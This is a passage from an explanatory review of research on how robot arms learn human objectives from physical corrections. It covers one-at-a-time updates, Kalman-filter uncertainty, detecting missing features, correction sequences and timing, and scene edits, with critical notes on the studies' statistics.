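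A similar problem affects the distance that the robot's estimate travelled through the space of possible weights. One-at-a-time learning shortened this distance (F = 26.82), but leaving out part of an update also shortens that step. The article's results section reports a significant difference only in the one-feature task, yet its discussion also lists a shorter path as a benefit in the two-feature task.

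The better weights did not measurably reduce people's effort. The choice of rule also had no main effect on the regret of the path the arm actually followed, though its effect again varied with the task. Perhaps the robot learned the better weights too late in a short motion for them to make much difference. They would be more useful if the robot kept them for the next cup.

In the survey, participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at learning what they meant to correct (F(1,33) = 5.09, p = 0.031) and said they were less likely to have to undo what it learned (F = 10.35, p < 0.01). They did not report more success in teaching the task, and they did not find mistakes significantly easier to undo. Participants knew which rule they were rating, so the explanation of the rule may have influenced their answers.

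This analysis handles repeated trials better than the first study's. Its 81 residual degrees of freedom match 12 people doing each of the four conditions twice, with a separate baseline for each person. It apparently does not account for differences in how much the rule helped each person, so the p-values may still be somewhat too small.

### Does the benefit grow with complexity?

Losey and colleagues hypothesise that one-at-a-time learning did better in the two-feature task because the teaching was more complex. One plausible mechanism is that when both weights are wrong, a push that fixes the cup's angle can undo progress on its height, and the next push can do the reverse. The all-at-once robot's alignment with the true objective did dip during this task. Losey and colleagues attribute the dip to people accidentally teaching the robot the wrong thing and having to reverse it.

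The study can't show that the benefit grows with complexity, though, because it compared only one wrong weight with two. The tasks also needed different kinds of correction: lowering a cup mostly takes a push, while changing its angle takes a twist, and people may be better or worse at keeping a twist from affecting other features. The simulation doesn't fit the hypothesis especially well either. Only one weight was wrong, but the noisy simulated person made about a third fewer corrections with the one-at-a-time rule. This suggests that the benefit depends at least partly on how often people disturb a feature that was already right, which need not depend on how many others are wrong.

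A larger set of features could make the rule less useful. Correcting ten weights would take at least ten time steps, with a different feature changing most in each, and each added feature is another that a push might accidentally change most. The researchers chose features that participants could easily interpret, and they acknowledge that larger and less intuitive sets need further study. To test their explanation, they would have to vary the number of wrong weights more widely while keeping the kind of correction the same, preferably with some participants who did not know how the robot learned.

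## How later research tested and changed the assumptions

Both learning rules assume that one best estimate of the weights is enough, that the robot has the right features, that each push can be interpreted on its own, and that people push because the robot is doing something wrong. Losey and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only a few features, all of them known to the robot. Other studies, often by the same researchers, have examined most of these assumptions, and some appeared before the journal article.

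In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan extended the idea that a push is evidence about a reward to many other human acts. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options, where each option corresponds to some robot behaviour and people are more likely to pick options whose behaviour earns more reward. For a push, the options are all the pushes the person could have made, and the bending formula gives the behaviour each would produce. For a demonstration, the options are whole paths. Switching the robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. A robot can then combine different kinds of evidence about the same reward, but it still needs an accurate model of the options the person had and how they chose.

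### Keeping track of uncertainty

The robot in the journal article keeps one estimate of the weights and forgets how much evidence produced it. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, had already proposed a remedy, which replaces the fixed learning rate α with a matrix K:

θ_new = θ_old + K(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

K is the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter also maintains a covariance matrix P, which records how uncertain the robot is about each weight. At every correction it computes

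K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

and then shrinks P to (I − KH)(P + M). N is the noise in people's corrections, and M allows for some drift in what they want. H describes how the feature counts of the best path change with the weights. Its columns are the vectors Jᵢ that the one-at-a-time rule simplifies for speed.

Suppose the robot is learning a single weight, H, N and the initial P are all 1, and M is 0. The gain is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. By the twenty-first it has fallen to 1/22, so one clumsy push hardly changes the estimate. A robot with a fixed learning rate would react to that push as strongly as to the first correction.

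The covariance also shows which weights are still uncertain. If a person pushes the arm away from a laptop that stands near a table, the robot may learn to avoid both. With the filter, it can detect that the laptop's weight is well established and the table's is not. It can then choose a starting position where the next correction will show whether to avoid the table too. If nobody is there to correct it, it can plan for the least favourable of several plausible sets of weights.

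Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only on simulated users. These users moved the single worst point on the robot's path towards where they wanted it, which violates the filter's assumption of unbiased noise. The filter still learned faster than the Preference Perceptron, the coactive learning algorithm that matches the all-at-once rule. A robot that also chose its own practice scenes, from 48 possibilities, did especially well when only one of the two weights was known in advance. Choosing scenes suits a training session better than a task in progress, because the robot can't rearrange the room in the middle of a task.

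### Pushes about something the robot cannot measure

Uncertainty about the weights does not help if the relevant feature is missing. A robot whose only feature is height will interpret every push as a correction to height, including one meant to level the cup. Bobu, Bajcsy and two colleagues presented a way to detect this problem in 2018, and Bobu and colleagues extended it in 2020.

One later approach adds a number β to the observation model, so that the probability of a push is proportional to exp(−β × cost). At β = 0 the person pushes at random, and at large β they push almost optimally. Most methods fix β in advance, but in this approach the robot estimates it. A low estimate means that none of the robot's hypotheses explains the push well.

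Estimating β and the weights together would take too long during a task, so the robot uses a shortcut. It computes u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push uₕ:

β̂ = k / 2λ(‖uₕ‖² − ‖u*‖²)

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose that k is 2, λ is 1, and only the downward part of a push affects height. A push of 1 unit down and 0.1 sideways wastes little force, and β̂ is 100. A push of 0.1 down and 1 sideways gives a β̂ of 1, which suggests that the person had something other than height in mind. A very light sideways touch would also score 100, because it wastes little force in absolute terms, though it would barely change the weights anyway.

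The researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew and used them to convert β̂ into w, the probability that a known feature explains the push. The robot multiplies its usual update by w, so it follows the all-at-once rule when w is 1 and ignores the push when w is 0. It estimates β̂ separately for each feature because people often change several features by accident. This method is close to the cautious alternative to one-at-a-time learning, in which the robot scales each update by the probability that the person meant it.

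Twelve people tested the method on a JACO arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Unlike the participants in the one-at-a-time study, they did not know how the learning methods worked. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they had to correct. When the feature was missing, estimating β gave significantly lower regret than fixing it (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ detectably. Participants also reported less unintended learning when β was estimated (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push to correct the cup's angle still doesn't level the cup.

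Bobu and colleagues also found cases where the method fails. In a test with full demonstrations, people kept the cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot could not measure. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, so the robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that they cared about avoiding the laptop. In another test, the robot had the right feature, the summed distance to the table, but people lowered the cup gradually. The mathematically best path drops straight to the table and stays there, so the method rated natural demonstrations as poor. A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing or that the model of the person is wrong, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

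*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020; published at a conference in 2021) extends this approach. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot stops and asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person gives "feature traces" by guiding the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. A small neural network learns a function that decreases along each trace. Every pair of points on a trace is a training example, so a trace of 21 points supplies 210 comparisons. The robot then uses the original push to set the new feature's weight.

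On a real arm, ten traces were enough for the network to learn a good approximation of most of the six features tested. The hardest feature to learn penalised passing between two objects. The network also had trouble when its input included both positions and orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The person has to interrupt the task to teach, which is less convenient than a quick push.

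Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), use no predefined features. They train three neural networks to score what the person did higher than slightly deformed versions of it, and to score a correction higher than the part of the robot's path it replaced. The same networks also learn from full demonstrations and from rankings of the robot's attempts. An optimiser then searches for a path with a high average score across the three networks.

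In a comparison with simulated people and a real UR10 arm, this method did no better than methods with features when the robot had every feature it needed, and it did worse in the cup task. When one feature was missing, it had lower regret in the laptop and cup tasks but not in the table task. When the robot had no features, it did better in all three tasks. Each robot had 20 interactions, and for this method the first was a full demonstration, so the comparison tested learning over repeated attempts. A robot that has to respond to one push within seconds still benefits from a good list of features.

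### Corrections that only make sense together

The all-at-once rule adds up pushes as if they were independent once the objective is known. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, the 2021 paper by Li and colleagues, describes a case where this fails. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong place, and the person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the right place but also squeezes or stretches the bag. The second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that considers the first push alone infers that the bag's shape is unimportant.

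The robot can instead score the whole sequence of corrections. For each candidate objective, it adds up the rewards of the corrected paths, giving less weight to older ones, and subtracts a penalty for total effort. It then compares the result with the best score that any sequence of that length could achieve. Finding that best score is slow, so the robot computes it beforehand for each candidate and only has to score the actual pushes during the task.

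Nine people tried the grocery task with two real robot arms, and the robot had to identify their assigned objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time with the sequence method, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated pushes as independent, which is no better than guessing. But the researchers designed this task so that no single push could be right. In a simpler simulation with one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence. The independence assumption probably does much less harm when a person pushes one robot arm to lower one mug, unless levelling the mug keeps undoing the previous correction.

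### How people actually correct robots

People's errors are hard to express as a formula, so *StROL* (2023), by Mehta, Meng, Bajcsy and Losey, uses simulated people to train the robot's learning rule. It starts from an existing online rule and modifies it to cope better with noisy and imperfect corrections. The robot then uses the modified rule with real people without further training. In a user study, the modified rule had consistently lower regret than existing online methods. Learning a rule from scratch worked in simple settings, but keeping the original rule mattered more as the environment became more complex. The approach depends on the simulated people making roughly the same mistakes as real ones.

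There was little direct evidence about those mistakes until 2025, when Wang, Wang and colleagues watched 60 people at Yale supervise a robot arm for *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person saw 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole and could guide the arm at any time. Without help, the competent version of the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials and the incompetent version in 25%. The experimenters told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script.

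The researchers reported that people withheld more of the necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and gave more unnecessary ones to the competent robot. They had expected people to trust the competent robot too much and the incompetent one too little. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

However, the published rates do not fit together:

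| Measure | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary corrections that people withheld | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful motions that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among uncorrected trials, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Failures among uncorrected trials, implied by the first two rows | about 26% | about 1% |

The last row can be calculated from the first two and the robots' success rates. For the incompetent robot, people left alone 11.3% of the 75% of trials that would fail and 98% of the 25% that would succeed, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected trials should have been failures. One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that the two robots' labels were swapped. Switching them back would give implied rates of about 4% and 9%, close to the reported ones, and the results would match the researchers' original predictions. The error could also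 lie elsewhere. Until someone checks the raw data, the study is better evidence that a robot's competence affects when people step in than of the direction of that effect.

People sometimes push the robot when they don't need to and fail to push when they should. Unnecessary pushes are a problem for both the fast learning rules and an exact Bayesian robot. The fast rules handle missing pushes fairly well, because they update only when someone pushes and so never treat the absence of a push as approval. An exact Bayesian robot would count that absence as evidence and could become more confident in a bad objective.

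The study also bears on the assumption that people weigh the quality of a correction against the effort it takes. Corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, but the correlation was weak in every condition. For an incompetent robot, it was weaker when the robot made its goal obvious early in the motion than when it took the most efficient route. These results are consistent with the assumed trade-off but don't show that people make it deliberately. The analysis also treated repeated corrections by the same person as independent.

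### What the timing of a correction adds

The learning rules use the direction and strength of a push but not when it began. Timing could be informative, because someone who waits until the arm is almost at the laptop has presumably accepted its motion until then. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using 3,585 corrections from 120 people doing the same shape-placing task. They trained one model to predict when people would step in, and combined it with another that inferred the intended goal from where the person grasped the arm and how they first moved it.

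The combination identified the goal better than either model alone when the data excluded corrections made in the last tenth of the motion. With those included, timing made the inference worse. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very near the goal. It is therefore most useful at the start of a fairly early correction, when the robot can still help the person finish it. Modeling when people intervene does not let the robot learn preferences about the speed or timing of its own motion, which remain outside the journal article's method.

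*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) converted 876 of these corrections into comparisons. In the version that worked best for inferring goals after a correction, the robot divides the corrected and planned paths into 30 matching steps and assumes that each corrected step is better than the matching planned step. It also assumes that the motion was getting steadily worse before the correction. The study also compared a linear value function (a weighted sum of features, like the reward in the journal article) with a small neural network.

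The neural network inferred the goal far more accurately, with an error of 0.073 using the stepwise comparisons, against 1.574 for the linear function. The error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the robot's probabilities for possible goals are from a target centred on the true goal, and is zero when they match. The comparisons from before the correction were better for predicting when the person would intervene. Using both kinds gave the lowest average error for goals, but it was not significantly lower than with the stepwise comparisons alone.

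This is weaker evidence against linear rewards in general than it appears from the numbers. The features described how the arm moved relative to a possible goal, such as its alignment and progress, and there is no particular reason to expect a weighted sum of them to identify a hole in a board. A reward for carrying a mug can be linear in height and tilt and still work well, since the designer can build the nonlinearity into the features. The training also used the true goals, and the learned values never controlled a robot, so the study doesn't show that people would have to correct a robot less if it used them.

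Wang and Fitzgerald compared these methods with an adapted version of MILE, an earlier method by Korkmaz and Bıyık that learns from both when and how people intervene. The original MILE updates the robot's policy directly. A robot that instead infers an objective can use it to replan when the table or laptop moves, but it needs a planner and a reward that can represent what the person wants.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

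Even a perfectly timed and aimed push leaves some ambiguity about what the person wants. Dragging the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. Some preferences concern only the objects around the robot, such as not wanting an open cup next to a laptop, and a person cannot convey these by pushing the arm.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person leave the robot's motion fixed and instead move objects in a virtual version of the scene until that motion becomes acceptable. Only the moved object can then explain the correction. In one test, a laptop stood beside a cup that the robot had no need to avoid. None of the models could distinguish the laptop from the cup when trained on traces in which the robot was moved. When the laptop was moved instead,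 a model that used the hand's position relative to each object learned roughly the right region to avoid. Two more flexible models marked too wide an area, and feature expansive reward learning failed to connect the preference with the laptop.

The researchers generated all the traces themselves, so the experiment shows that scene edits can convey this information but not that ordinary users would provide it. They plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. Someone with a hand already on the arm will probably just push it, since editing the virtual scene would require them to stop and open it.
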